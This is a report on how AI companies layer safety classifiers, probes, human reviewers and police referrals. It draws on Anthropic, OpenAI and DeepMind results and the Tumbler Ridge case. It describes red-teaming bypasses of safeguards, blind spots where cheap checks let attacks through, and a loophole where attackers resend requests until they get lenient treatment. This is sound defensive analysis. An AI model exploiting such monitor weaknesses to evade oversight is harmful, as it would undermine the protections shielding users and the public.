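A cheap detector might give harmful and harmless requests scores that form bell curves 3 standard deviations apart. If it blocks requests by itself and the company accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, it catches 46% of harmful requests. If it instead sends flagged requests to an expensive check, the company might let it flag 10% of harmless requests, and it then flags 96% of harmful ones. If the expensive check clears 99% of the harmless requests it receives and blocks about 95% of the harmful ones, and the two checks make mistakes independently,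 the cascade still blocks 0.1% of harmless requests but catches 91% of harmful ones.

The cheap check also makes the expensive check's flags more reliable, because it raises the proportion of harmful requests among those the expensive check scores. If 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful and the expensive check ran on every request, about 1% of its flags would be correct. In the cascade, about 1 in 1,000 escalated requests is harmful, and about 8% of the expensive check's flags are correct.

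### Errors in series and in parallel

Checks are in series if the pipeline blocks a request only when every check flags it. Their catch rates then multiply. If the cheap check catches 98% of harmful requests and the expensive one catches 95% of the harmful requests that reach it, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%. Five checks in series, each catching 98% of the harmful requests that reach it, would catch only about 90%.

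If the cheap check catches 98% of harmful requests, even a perfect expensive check can't raise the total above 98%, because the requests that the cheap check misses never reach it. Developers therefore have to choose the lower threshold mainly to avoid misses. For one of its cascades, Anthropic chose a threshold at which the cheap check flagged the vast majority of examples from its own red-teaming, in which people try to get past the safeguards.

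Checks are in parallel if a flag from any one of them is enough to block. In this case the misses multiply, so checks that miss 2% and 5% of harmful requests together miss only 0.1%. But false alarms add up. Five independent checks with a false positive rate of 0.1% each have a combined rate of

1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

Out of 1,000,000 harmless requests, the checks together block about 5,000, instead of the 1,000 they would block at a combined rate of 0.1%. To keep the combined rate at 0.1%, each check would have to block only about 0.02% of harmless requests.

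A company can end up in this position without planning it. Separate teams might build classifiers for biology, cybersecurity, fraud, self-harm and the copying of the model. Each team could meet its own limit on false alarms while users faced the combined false alarms from all five classifiers.

### When checks make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that the checks make errors independently. In practice, different checks often misclassify the same requests. The table below shows how much this can matter for two checks. The cheap one catches 98% of harmful requests and flags 10% of harmless ones, and the expensive one catches 95% and flags 1%. "Full overlap" means that the cheap check also flags everything the expensive one would flag.

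| | Independent errors | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|
| In series: harmful requests caught | 93.1% | 95% |
| In series: harmless requests blocked | 0.1% | 1% |
| In parallel: harmful requests caught | 99.9% | 98% |
| In parallel: harmless requests blocked | 10.9% | 10% |

Overlap slightly improves a cascade's catch rate, but here it can multiply false alarms by ten. The harmless requests that reach the expensive check have already looked suspicious to one detector, so they are harder than average to classify. A company that measures the expensive check's false positive rate on ordinary traffic will probably underestimate how often the cascade blocks harmless users. It should measure the rate on escalated requests instead.

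Running two checks in parallel may add little protection if both miss the same attacks, as can happen when they are trained on the same examples. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trains the model to handle biology requests safely and trains its classifiers in a separate process "to decorrelate our safeguards".

*Constitutional Classifiers++* offers some evidence that different kinds of detector make different mistakes. Anthropic's researchers compared how three detectors ranked a set of recorded attacks: a probe on the chatbot's internal activations and two separate language models of different sizes that read the text. The two language models' rankings were more similar to each other than the probe's ranking was to the larger model's, although all three detectors were trained on the same kind of data.

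Averaging the probe's score with the larger model's let through fewer attacks than averaging the two language models' scores. The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the larger model.

### Anthropic's four systems

Anthropic compared four sets of classifiers that look for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

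- **Last generation:** one classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer.
- **Exchange classifier:** a single classifier reads the answer together with the prompt.
- **Two-stage cascade:** a small model reads every exchange and passes about 10% of traffic to a classifier about three times its size.
- **Production-grade:** a probe replaces the small model and escalates about 5.5% of traffic.

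The company paid red-teamers up to $35,000 to find ways past each system. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts |
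|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Production-grade | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 |

Anthropic reports that the small model accounted for about 77% of the two-stage cascade's compute. If the small model uses a third as much compute as the large classifier and 10% of traffic goes on to the large one, the cascade uses 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.433 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The small model's share is then 0.333 / 0.433, or 77%, which matches the reported figure.

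By these figures, the cascade should use 2.3 times less compute than the large classifier alone. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but Anthropic attributes a threefold reduction to an updated large classifier. That leaves a factor of only 1.8 for the cascade, so some of the figures must be rough. By either estimate, the updated classifier saved more compute than the cascade did.

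Because the small model used most of the compute, halving the share of escalated traffic to 5% would have reduced the total by only about 12%. Anthropic saved far more by replacing the small model with a probe, which reuses numbers that the chatbot has already computed. In the paper's example, a probe that reads every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

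**How the production-grade system decides.** It has no upper threshold, so even the highest probe score leads to a second check and never directly to a block. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the logits of both scores:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe gives 0.9 and the classifier gives 0.3, the combined score is about 0.70. If the probe gives 0.6 and the classifier gives 0.001, the combined score is about 0.05. A high probe score therefore still counts when the classifier's score is low, whereas in an ordinary series the classifier's score could override it completely.

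Anthropic measured the refusal rate in a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The system processed real requests and recorded its decisions without acting on them. Of every million requests, the probe escalated about 55,000 to the second check, and the system would have refused about 500. Blocking everything the probe flagged would have led to about 110 times as many refusals. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so scientists benefit most from the second check.

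The production-grade system's refusal rate of 0.05% is less than a seventh of the 0.38% that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 for the original Constitutional Classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses that older figure when it describes the reduction as dramatic. But the new rate is only about a third lower than the 0.073% for the table's last-generation system, Anthropic's more recent implementation of the same design. The production-grade system also refuses 120 to 140 more requests per million than the exchange classifier or the two-stage cascade.

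The production-grade system had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. If the system had been only as robust as the last generation, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about 12% of the time. The difference between the production-grade system and the two-stage cascade could easily be due to chance.

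Anthropic also changed half the questions and the payment rules after testing the first two systems, and the classifiers protected different Claude models. Some of the production-grade system's robustness may also come from refusing more than the other cascade does. The results are good evidence that Anthropic cut computation by a factor of about 40 relative to the exchange classifier without an obvious loss of protection, but weaker evidence that protection improved.

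No attack on the production-grade system obtained detailed answers to all eight questions in an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming. No attack on the two-stage cascade did so during the paid programme either, but experts working outside the programme later found attacks that did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic also learned that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through, however good the classifiers were. A cascade has more connections that can fail than a single check. For example, developers have to decide whether to allow or block an escalated request if the second check times out.

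### OpenAI's two tiers

In the system OpenAI described for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, fast classifiers determine only whether a conversation is about biology and chemistry or about cybersecurity. If any of them flags the content, it goes to a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. That model identifies which part of OpenAI's list of threats the answer falls under, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. This model can be slow because it runs on only part of the traffic.

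A topic filter only has to recognise a request's subject, so it can be simple and still miss little. However, it also escalates biology students' harmless questions. The number of requests it escalates depends on how popular the subject is, and programmers ask about security constantly. Anthropic's cheap check looks for signs of an attack instead, so it can ignore most ordinary biology questions but has a harder judgement to make. In both designs, as in any series of checks, a harmful request that the cheap check doesn't recognise never reaches the expensive one.

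OpenAI reduces the risk of missing relevant conversations by running several topic classifiers in parallel. Some classify the text and others use the model's activations. If two classifiers each missed 5% of relevant conversations independently, together they would miss 0.25%. Using more classifiers produces more false alarms, but each one only leads to another check.

For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds another cascade that works while Astra is writing. If a classifier finds signs in the model's activations that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer on the user's screen and runs a separate check, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. A false alarm from the activation classifier therefore briefly delays the answer. Developers must retrain these classifiers for every new model because each model's activations have different patterns.

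SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, tested Astra in a configuration with safeguards, which gives some idea of how the layers perform together. In the results, which OpenAI published, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, so false alarms rose almost fivefold. The figures include Astra's own refusals as well as blocks, so they don't show how much the two tiers contributed.

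### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade with a lower and an upper threshold. The low-compute check was one of their cyberattack probes, and the high-compute check was a general Gemini model with written instructions for classifying requests. The table compares the probe they selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash. "Jailbreaks" are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

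| | Probe alone | Gemini 2.5 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red-teaming prompts missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.64% | 2.04% |

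The overall error uses the weights discussed earlier. Flash did somewhat better overall, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. According to the paper's text, another version of the probe outperformed all the language models, but its error in the results is 2.50%, worse than both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks and raised fewer false alarms on security questions, while Flash was better at spotting attacks that developed over several messages. Because their strengths differ, a cascade can outperform either one alone. In the researchers' tests, the cascade had the lowest error when it accepted the probe's decision for extreme scores and sent about 8% of requests to Flash (an appendix puts the share at about 3%). Sending more requests to Flash increased both error and cost. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade could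 achieve a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, which would mean sending Flash only about 2% of requests.

The 95% intervals are wide, and the researchers warn that they overlap for most of the settings. For the probe, the intervals show how much the result might change if the team trained another 100 versions and picked the best. For Flash, they show only the uncertainty from the limited number of test prompts.

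To calculate the cascade's intervals, the researchers approximated its error as

(share kept by the probe × probe error) + (share sent to Flash × Flash error)

This would be right if the cascade sent requests to Flash at random. But a weighted average can't be lower than the smaller of the two errors, so under this formula the cascade could never beat Flash. The intervals are therefore only a rough guide to how certain the improvement is. The researchers also found the best setting by trying many thresholds on the test data, so the cascade may look slightly better than it would on new requests.

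A more expensive model isn't always a better second check. Flash gave better results than Pro at every level of spending, even though the researchers left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. No second check can catch attacks that score below the lower threshold. The probe missed 42.5% of the automated red-teaming prompts, and Flash would receive only the missed prompts whose scores fell inside the band.

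### Where to place the band

Placing the band around the score where the cheap check is least certain can waste most of the benefit. The next table uses the detector from the start of this report as the cheap check, with 100 harmful requests in 1,000,000. The costs and the expensive check are the same as in the two-threshold example. The table assumes that the detector's scores are true probabilities and that the expensive check is equally accurate at every score.

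| Probabilities that lead to escalation | Requests escalated | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (block at 0.048) | 0 | 14.6 | 117 | 2,040 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 13 | 30.9 | 6 | 3,120 |
| 0.001 to 0.49 | 2,110 | 4.6 | 29 | 710 |
| 0.0001 to 0.49 | 8,980 | 2.5 | 98 | 1,190 |
| 0.001 and above | 2,180 | 7.9 | 21 | 1,010 |

A band from 0.4 to 0.6 is worse than having no cascade. Only 13 requests in a million fall inside it, and the pipeline allows everything below 0.4, including many harmful requests that the single threshold of 0.048 would have blocked.

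Lowering the bottom of the band from 0.001 to 0.0001 wastes money in the opposite way. The company pays for more than four times as many checks and blocks 69 more harmless requests, but catches only two more harmful ones. The change would be worthwhile if a miss were more than about 66 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 20 times.

The last row has no upper threshold, so the expensive check can override the detector even when the detector's score is very high. This nearly doubles the misses compared with the best band. Anthropic's weighted sum is one way to avoid these extra misses without letting the probe block anything by itself.

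In practice, scores are seldom true probabilities, and the expensive check's accuracy varies from one score to another. Kramár and colleagues therefore find the band from labelled examples. They sort the examples by probe score and start by sending everything to the language model. They then reduce calls to the model from both ends, by letting the probe allow the lowest-scoring requests or flag the highest-scoring ones. For each group of requests, they calculate how much the error would rise per call saved, and they start with the group that has the smallest rise, whichever end it comes from.

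This method can produce a lopsided band because it escalates requests based on whether the expensive model would do better than the probe. A request isn't worth escalating if both models are equally likely to be wrong about it, however uncertain the probe's score is.

If a company's budget falls between the costs of two of these policies, it could choose randomly between them for each request. Kramár and colleagues point out that this creates a security risk, because an attacker could resend the same request until it received the more lenient treatment. The policy with the lowest error involves no random choice, so a company that can afford it avoids the problem.

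## Sending cases to human reviewers and to the police

Human review is the most expensive check in many pipelines. A reviewer can read the rest of a conversation, recognise a joke, or notice that a threat names a real school. But reviewers are slow and make mistakes, and a company can hire only so many, so it needs a rule for choosing which cases they see.

### When a person is worth the cost

C. K. Chow, an engineer who studied machines that read printed characters, published a rule in 1970 for when a machine should leave a decision to a person. The machine should ask a person only when its own best choice has a higher expected loss than asking.

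Suppose again that a miss costs 100 and a false alarm costs 5. A review costs 2, which is 40 times as much as the second model in the earlier cascade, and for now the reviewer is always right. If *p* is the probability of harm, the expected costs are:

- **Allow:** 100*p*
- **Block:** 5(1 − *p*)
- **Review:** 2

Review has the lowest expected loss when allowing and blocking both have an expected loss above 2. This is true of allowing when *p* is above 0.02, and of blocking when *p* is below 0.6. The pipeline should therefore allow requests with *p* below 0.02, block those above 0.6 and send the rest to a reviewer.

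A review saves the most at a probability of 0.048, the threshold for a pipeline without reviewers. Allowing and blocking each cost about 4.76 there, so a review that cost more than 4.76 would never be worthwhile. A review saves only 0.50 at a probability of 0.5, where the detector might seem least certain, because blocking costs 2.50 there.

Chow treated all mistakes as equally bad. In a yes-or-no decision, the machine therefore picks the more likely answer, which has at most a 50% chance of being wrong. Asking a person is never worthwhile if the burden of asking is more than half as bad as a mistake.

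### Reviewers who make mistakes

Now suppose reviewers miss 10% of the harmful requests they see and wrongly block 5% of the harmless ones. The expected cost of a review rises from 2 to

2 + 10*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*)

and the range in which it is worthwhile shrinks.

| Reviewers' mistakes | Probabilities worth reviewing |
|---|---|
| None | 0.02 to 0.6 |
| Miss 10% of harmful requests, block 5% of harmless ones | 0.025 to 0.19 |
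| Miss 30% of harmful requests, block 5% of harmless ones | 0.032 to 0.079 |

The upper limit falls much further than the lower limit rises. If a request has a 30% chance of being harmful, blocking it has an expected loss of 3.5. Sending it to a reviewer who misses 10% of harm has an expected loss of about 5.2, because the reviewer might let a harmful request through.

Reviewers may well miss a larger share of harmful cases when such cases are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport baggage scans. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did.

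People also defer to machines. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed a problem, these participants noticed it less often than people who had no aid. Many also followed the aid's wrong advice when their instruments contradicted it.

Neither experiment involved content moderators, but both give companies reasons to test their own. A company can slip cases with known answers into the queue to measure how many its reviewers miss. It can also hide the detector's score until the reviewer has decided, since a reviewer who simply agrees with the score adds a cost of 2 without adding any information.

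Under Chow's rule, whether a case goes to a reviewer depends only on the classifier's uncertainty, not on what the reviewer knows. A classifier might give two requests the same 30% chance of being harmful, one because it uses teenage slang and the other because it describes an unusual chemical reaction. A reviewer who knows the slang could settle the first case in seconds but might only be guessing about the second.

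In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag proposed training the machine on people's past decisions as well as on the correct answers. If all mistakes are equally bad and asking a person carries no penalty, the machine should defer whenever the person is more likely to be right than the machine's best answer.

Their method adds a third output, "defer", to the labels "harmful" and "harmless". The model divides its probability among the three, and its loss on each training example is

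−ln(probability of the correct label) − *h* × ln(probability of "defer")

where *h* is 1 if the person judged that example correctly and 0 if not. Suppose that, among requests of a certain kind, 70% are harmful and reviewers judge 90% correctly. The loss is lowest when the three probabilities are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9, or about 37% for "harmful", 16% for "harmless" and 47% for "defer". "Defer" is the largest, so the case goes to a person. If reviewers judged only 60% of such requests correctly, "harmful" would be the largest and the machine would decide.

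The method needs examples where the company knows both the reviewer's decision and the right answer. In moderation, the right answer usually comes from other people, such as a panel of senior staff. The model also learns the strengths of the reviewers whose decisions it was trained on, so a company that moves its review work to a new team may have to retrain it.

### More cases than reviewers can read

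There can be more cases worth reviewing than reviewers have time for. The next table uses the detector from the start of this report and assumes that 100 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, that each score is the true probability that a request is harmful, and that reviewers make no mistakes.

| | No reviewers | Review from 0.02 to 0.6 | Review from 0.04 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests reviewed | 0 | 262 | 116 |
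| Harmful requests missed | 14.6 | 10.7 | 13.7 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 117 | 5 | 29 |
| Total cost, including reviews | 2,040 | 1,620 | 1,750 |

A service that handled a billion requests a day and sent 262 in every million to human reviewers would need 262,000 reviews a day. If each reviewer could read 200 cases a day, that would take about 1,300 reviewers working each day.

A company with enough staff for only 116 reviews per million should narrow the range from both ends to 0.04–0.2, the range it would choose if each review cost 4 instead of 2. It then keeps about 69% of the saving with 44% of the reviews. If it kept the wider range and reviewed a random 116 of the 262 cases, it would keep only 44% of the saving.

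If the system allows requests while they wait for review, a backlog has the same effect as a higher threshold, although nobody decided to raise it. If the system holds them instead, few chatbot users would wait hours for an answer. Human review therefore suits decisions about accounts better than decisions about single answers, because a company can still suspend an account the next day.

### Predicting when a language model needs help

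Many moderation systems now use a general-purpose language model to make the initial decision. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested ways to predict when such a model is wrong, so that a person could check those cases. Most of the researchers work at Zefr, a company that moderates content for advertisers.

They trained a simple statistical model, a ridge regression, to estimate the chance that the language model's answer was correct. It combined three kinds of signal:

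- **Output probabilities**, such as how far the chosen label was ahead of the runner-up
- **Stated confidence**, which the language model gave as a number from 0 to 100 and as a band from "very low" to "very high"
- **Reasons for doubt**, which the language model could give by answering "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition" instead of yes or no

The researchers also tried signals from the model's written reasoning but left them out of the results. As in Apple's tests, reasoning made the model more confident without making its confidence more reliable.

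One dataset contained 1,680 English texts that OpenAI had published for testing moderation, labelled for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. The other contained 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, covering violence and war, drugs and alcohol, and content for children. A review cost 64% as much as a mistake. The table gives some of the reported costs in dollars. The simple rules escalated a case when a single measure of the output probabilities indicated uncertainty.

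| Language model and data | Trust every answer | Best simple rule | Combined signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, texts | 127 | 132 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, texts | 127 | 122 | 77 |
| gpt-4o-mini, videos | 42 | 37 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, videos | 42 | 80 | 45 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, videos | 42 | 38 | 39 |

The combined signals seem to cut gpt-4o-mini's cost on texts by 70%, mostly because the cost formula counts each caught mistake twice. The formula adds a cost for every mistake that nobody caught, but it also subtracts the cost of a mistake for every one that a reviewer caught. Elkan warned about this kind of error.

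The costs can be recalculated from other figures in the paper. The test set had about 900 items, and gpt-4o-mini was wrong on 150 of them. The combined signals sent 148 answers to reviewers, and the reported accuracy scores imply that about 105 of those were wrong. The best simple rule sent 331, of which about 117 were wrong. If each uncaught mistake costs 1, the totals at different review costs are:

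| Cost of a review | Trust every answer | Best simple rule | Combined signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 150 | 165 | 104 |
| 0.64 | 150 | 245 | 140 |
| 0.9 | 150 | 331 | 178 |

At the paper's review cost of 0.64, the combined signals save about 7% compared with trusting every answer. They save about 31% if reviews cost 0.4 and lose money if reviews cost 0.9, though a company with more expensive reviewers would presumably escalate fewer cases. At all three prices, they do much better than the simple rule, which costs more than having no reviewers.

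Chow's rule advises against paying 0.64 for a review here, because that is more than half the cost of a mistake. About 71% of the escalated answers were wrong, so the system could have reversed all 148 of them. That would have left 43 mistakes, at a cost of 43, whereas reviewing them cost 95. This wouldn't work for every case, because an answer of "inconclusive" has no opposite. The reviews look more worthwhile if some mistakes are far worse than others, as they are in most safety work. But Bachar and colleagues gave every mistake the same cost, which they estimated from the customers a business would lose, leaving out harm to anyone else.

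The study's most useful idea may be distinguishing between reasons for doubt. A senior reviewer may be able to find missing evidence. But if the policy doesn't cover a case, reviewers can only guess what the company would want, so Bachar and colleagues suggest sending such cases to the people who write the policy.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

For threats of violence, human reviewers at OpenAI decide whether to ban the user and whether to tell the police. In February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 but had not told the police.

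Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what had happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. According to O’Leary (2026), events took this course:

1. In June 2025, an automated system detected the account.
2. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police.
3. OpenAI banned the account. It made no referral, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.
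4. The shooter also used a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company didn't discover this account at the time.
5. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI found the second account and gave it to the police.

Detection therefore worked on the first account, which an automated system picked out from those of hundreds of millions of users. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a University of Minnesota law journal, about a dozen employees saw the posts, which described scenarios involving gun violence. Detection failed on the second account, but it is impossible to say how much that mattered because OpenAI hasn't published what the shooter wrote in either account.

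The dispute over the first account is about the threshold for referring a case to the police. The reviewers judged the evidence strong enough for a ban but too weak for a referral. A referral should require stronger evidence, because a mistaken one can bring armed officers to someone's door, while a mistaken ban takes away a chatbot account. But the ban did little to protect anyone in Tumbler Ridge. It removed one account, and OpenAI could learn nothing more from that account once the shooter stopped using it.

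OpenAI has since changed its threshold for referring users to the police. In 2025, it said it might refer a case that involved "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as Al-Sibai reported for the news site Futurism. Many users were angry at the time that OpenAI would report anyone at all. By the time of the letter, the company had made its criteria "more flexible", because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today.

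A rule that required a target, a means and a time would catch only one in eight genuine plots if each detail appeared in half of them, independently of the other two. People probably leave out such details often, since they have no reason to give a chatbot a complete plan.

OpenAI said it had begun revising the criteria "several months" before the letter, so it may have adopted the new ones before the shooting. According to Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*, the company didn't answer questions about when it adopted them. The date matters because a company that lowers its referral threshold can recheck accounts it has already banned. The letter doesn't mention any such check.

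### British Columbia's lawsuit

British Columbia sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco in September 2026. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police about the account and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested these allegations. In its reply, OpenAI expressed sympathy and promised to cooperate with governments and the police, but didn't address the claim about its leaders.

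If the allegation is true, the company's leaders applied a higher threshold than the reviewers did to the same evidence. Better criteria for reviewers wouldn't have helped, because the leaders could still have overruled them. O'Leary's letter describes a single decision by the company and doesn't mention a disagreement.

The province also claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the shooting. That depends on what the police would have learned more than seven months before the attack, and what they could have done about it then. The conversations might help answer this, but British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give them to the province.

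Victims and their families had already filed similar claims in California. Weichel reports that OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of them, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health care, firearms rules and schools, and because many of the witnesses and records are there.

### What OpenAI refers now

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the current process. Classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools flag an account or conversation. Trained reviewers then read the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, find a violation or pass it on for closer review. A small number of serious cases go to a deeper investigation, which rates the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI tells the police when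 it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI's description doesn't mention any appeal against a referral to the police. It is hard to see how one could work, since the police may need to act before the user knows. Mistaken referrals are therefore much harder to undo than most other actions in a pipeline.

From July to September 2026, OpenAI reported users to the authorities more than 200 times. It announced the total in a post on 30 October, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The post didn't include totals for earlier quarters, break the referrals down by country or give the number that had led to an arrest. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. That is roughly one referral in the quarter for every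 4.5 million weekly users.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry.

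The farmer spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail. An arrest doesn't show whether a referral was right, so even a full count of arrests wouldn't show how many were.

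The same post announced some milder actions. When a conversation suggests that someone is fixating on seriously harming another person, ChatGPT will be able to end the chat. If this happens repeatedly, OpenAI may pause the account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI can use these actions when a referral would be premature, but they don't warn a possible victim.

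OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It hasn't committed to publishing the number of wrongful referrals, the figure people would most need to judge its threshold.

### How low the referral threshold should be

David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants Canada to set a minimum threshold at which every AI company must report a user. After the shooting, he argued that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no consequences for failing to meet them, Global News reported. The case for a lower threshold is that eight people died, and a wrongful police visit seems a small harm compared with a chance of saving them.

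But attackers are so rare that a company can make a great many wrongful referrals for each attack it might prevent. Suppose that 90 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users are planning an attack, and that the detectors and reviewers together distinguish them from everyone else as accurately as the detector at the start of this report distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. Both the 90 and the accuracy are invented.

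| Share of harmless users referred | Wrongful referrals | Attackers referred, out of 90 | Wrongful referrals per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 90 | 29 | 3 |
| 1 in 1 million | 900 | 44 | 20 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9,000 | 61 | 147 |

Going from the top row to the middle one adds about 50 referrals of innocent people for each extra attacker found, and going from the middle row to the bottom one adds nearly 500. The choice of threshold has to account for these ratios, because someone who compares only a single missed shooting with a single mistaken police visit will want the lowest threshold available.

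Some people would accept 500 wrongful referrals for each prevented attack, because a mass shooting can kill many people and most police visits end with just a conversation. But a referral exposes someone's private messages, and Van Dort points out that an unexpected visit can startle people and escalate into serious harm. People with violent thoughts may also stop mentioning them to a chatbot that could have directed them to help. The benefit is also less certain than the table suggests, because the police can't stop every attacker they hear about. If they stopped only half, the number of wrongful referrals for each prevented attack would double, to about 100 or 1,000.

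The police also have a queue, and if 9,000 of every 9,061 reports concern people who aren't planning anything, officers may start to treat the reports as routine, like the operators of Axelsson's intrusion alarms. Lowering the threshold could then draw attention away from the 29 attackers who would have stood out under the strict one.

Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, opposes lowering the threshold and wants the government to require openness instead. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he argues that a duty to report suspicious writing would presumably apply to emails, text messages and stored documents as well as chatbots, so companies would be watching almost everything people write. Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the Tumbler Ridge account would have been better than only banning it, but he would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed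 it.

Geist's proposal would require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and the yearly totals of their disclosures to the police. If those standards turned out to be too strict, the government could develop uniform ones. Both Geist and Eby would accept a common standard, but they disagree about whether the country has enough information to set one now.

The referral figures support Geist on that point. More than 200 referrals in a quarter could mean that OpenAI is too cautious or that it is reporting harmless people, and nobody outside the company can tell which. A government that set a threshold today would be guessing at every number in the table above. But publishing standards doesn't by itself change them, and yearly totals without outcomes wouldn't settle the question either. Companies would need to record, as far as the police can tell them, how many referrals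 led the police to a real danger and how many led to nothing.

US and Canadian law allow a company to disclose a user's messages in an emergency but don't require it to. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to tell the authorities promptly about serious threats to life. Van Dort proposes requiring companies to report serious threats to a tipline, where independent experts would decide which cases to send to the police.

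The model for the tipline is the American system for reporting the sexual exploitation of children, in which companies must report material they know about to a national centre. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports from the company in the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many per quarter as its referrals over violence. Some of that material is easier to identify than threats are, because software can match files against known images. Without that kind of matching, the tipline's experts would face the same hard judgements about threats as OpenAI's reviewers, often with less of the user's history.

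An expert tipline would still have two advantages. Its staff would have no product to protect, and they could apply one threshold to every company's reports. But a company that had to report everything its algorithms flagged would hand over the private conversations of many harmless users. If it reported only what its own reviewers considered serious, the company's threshold would again determine which cases the experts saw. Van Dort concedes that mandatory reporting may not resolve cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat wasn't clearly credible and imminent.

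## Changing thresholds, detectors and actions after launch

OpenAI could lower its threshold for police referrals without changing the detectors that flag accounts. Companies can also retrain a detector or change what happens to the content it flags. Users often can't tell which change a company has made, because they only notice fewer refusals.

### Three ways to answer a complaint

Suppose users complain about the detector from the start of this report, which, in a million requests, catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and blocks about 1,000 harmless ones. The company could raise the threshold, switch to the better detector described earlier, or keep the current threshold and detector but send flagged requests to a fallback model instead of blocking them. The table uses the earlier costs of 100 for a miss and 5 for a wrongful block. Rerouting costs 1 for a harmless request and 10 for a harmful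 one.

| | Requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
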